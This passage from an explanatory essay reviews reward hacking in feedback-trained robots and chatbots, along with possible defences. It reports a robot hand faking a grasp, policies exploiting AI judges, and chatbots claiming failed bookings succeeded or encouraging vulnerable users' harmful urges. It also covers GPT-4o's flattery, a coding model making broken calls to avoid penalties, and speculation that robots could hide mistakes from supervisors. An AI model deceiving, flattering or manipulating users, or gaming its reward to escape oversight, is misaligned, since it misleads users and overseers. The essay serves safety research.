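The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn from human comparisons how to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

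Fresh feedback didn't prevent the problem. People were comparing the robot's recent behaviour during training, and they kept approving the trick because the picture looked right. This is a single example, with no figures for how often this happens. The repair worked because someone had noticed the trick and understood it.

### Robots trained by automatic judges

The robot evidence from 2026 shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with automatic judges giving the feedback. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, almost all simulated, using only a model's scores of the video. With GPT-5 as the judge, the robots reached 50% success on only 7 tasks, and with Gemini-3-Pro on only 5. In most failures, the judge's scores rose even though the robot still wasn't doing the task.

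Schroeder and colleagues found that the judges repeatedly missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when the gripper was merely close to the object or lined up with it. With their own judge, which they trained to reason about each moment of a video, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When it failed, it was usually because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. A version trained only on expert videos was much easier to exploit, so training a judge on failed attempts seems important. Both general models are now more than a generation old, but in tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol still missed most of the setbacks in robot videos.

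In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained by a vision-language model collected high scores on an assembly task without completing it once. A person would easily catch some of the mistakes behind such results. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded.

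A policy can exploit a judge even without further training. A robot can sample several movements, have a program score them and carry out the one with the highest score. If one movement in a hundred earns a top score by mistake, the chance of sampling at least one such movement rises from 1% with a single sample to 63% with 100. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the VLA π0.5 on 60 simulated cases, after deliberately adding errors to the scoring program. As the number of candidates grew, the program's scores for the chosen movements drifted away from the accurate ones. Correcting the program's scores and choosing less greedily both helped, but only in some settings.

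These studies all used software to judge the robots. They show that robot policies readily exploit scoring errors, but not how often a person in the same room would make errors a robot could exploit.

### Thumbs up for the wrong answer

The closest evidence about approval from users comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the false grasp, since the user could see only the claim.

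In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and some approved of answers that encouraged those urges. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice.

A model can earn more approval by telling two groups of users apart. If it gives everyone sensible advice, 98% of users approve, but the other 2% approve only if it encourages them. Averages would barely show the harm, because even if nine in ten of these susceptible users received a harmful answer, those answers would make up less than 2% of the total. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

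Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

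All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The experiments show that the training method can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but they don't measure how common such users are.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

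Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Users' approval thus helped cause the problem and then hide it. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI published no test of the thumbs data alone, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

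Training on real reactions can also teach a model to avoid being judged. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor updates its programming model from users' responses, as often as every five hours. The company used to discard any example with an incorrect tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

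Robots could easily develop habits like these. If a lab discards every attempt that ends in an emergency stop, a robot may learn to trigger the stop when a task is going badly. If takeovers are the only penalty, as in RLIF, a robot could learn to make its mistakes where the supervisor can't see them.

### What would have to hold for robots?

The findings of Williams and colleagues could carry over only to robots that learn from their users' approval. Most of the systems in earlier sections learn instead from takeovers or success marks, which people provide while trying to get a task done. These signals can also be wrong, but people have less reason to use them to reward flattery.

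The robot would also have to tell its users apart. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model they are judging, so Williams and colleagues expect them to be harder to target. A household robot with a camera would see who was in the room, and it could learn to rush its work except when working for someone who checks it.

Finally, the robot would need enough feedback to learn which behavior wins approval from which people. The chatbot experiment with susceptible users used 76,800 different starting situations, while someone teaching a robot at home may judge a few dozen attempts. This makes targeting unlikely for a robot that learns only from its owner, and more plausible for a single policy trained on feedback from thousands of homes. Physical work also leaves evidence. An owner will eventually find a broken mug, but the harm from bad advice may be hard to trace.

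### Defences and what gets past them

A simple defence, suggested by the broken mug, is to ask for the judgement later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A traveller who rates the booking at the airport won't reward a false confirmation. A robot's owner could rate the washing-up when they next take out a plate. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

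The robot then has fewer answers to learn from, and each one covers hundreds of movements. Waiting also helps only if the consequences appear before the person answers. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users acted on the chatbot's advice before they gave their later ratings. The harmful choices felt good at first, so the chatbot learned to steer users towards them.

Another defence is to check the outcome without relying on how it looks. A force sensor in the gripper would have exposed the false grasp at once. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, the simulator checked the outcome, but it had access to the position of every object, which a robot in a real kitchen lacks.

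An outcome check also covers only what someone thought to measure. Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't mention. This failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. If the robot trains on the check, it may learn to exploit it too, so it makes sense to keep some checks out of training.

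People can do part of this work before training starts. Luo and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the untrained robot's attempts and checking whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This check correctly predicted the effect of training in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could do the labelling by watching videos. But the person has to know which kind of failure to look for, and the check can't detect tricks the robot discovers only during training.

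Several judges are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly approves 10% of failures, independently of the others, the majority wrongly approves 2.8%. If all three watch the same video, they could make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay at 10%. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are separate reward models, yet training with either one made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

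A robot may benefit more from a second camera view than from a second automatic judge. When Liang and colleagues hid the most informative view, nearly every judge became less accurate. Judges that could take in several views at once recovered the missing information, although their verdicts still depended on which view came first.
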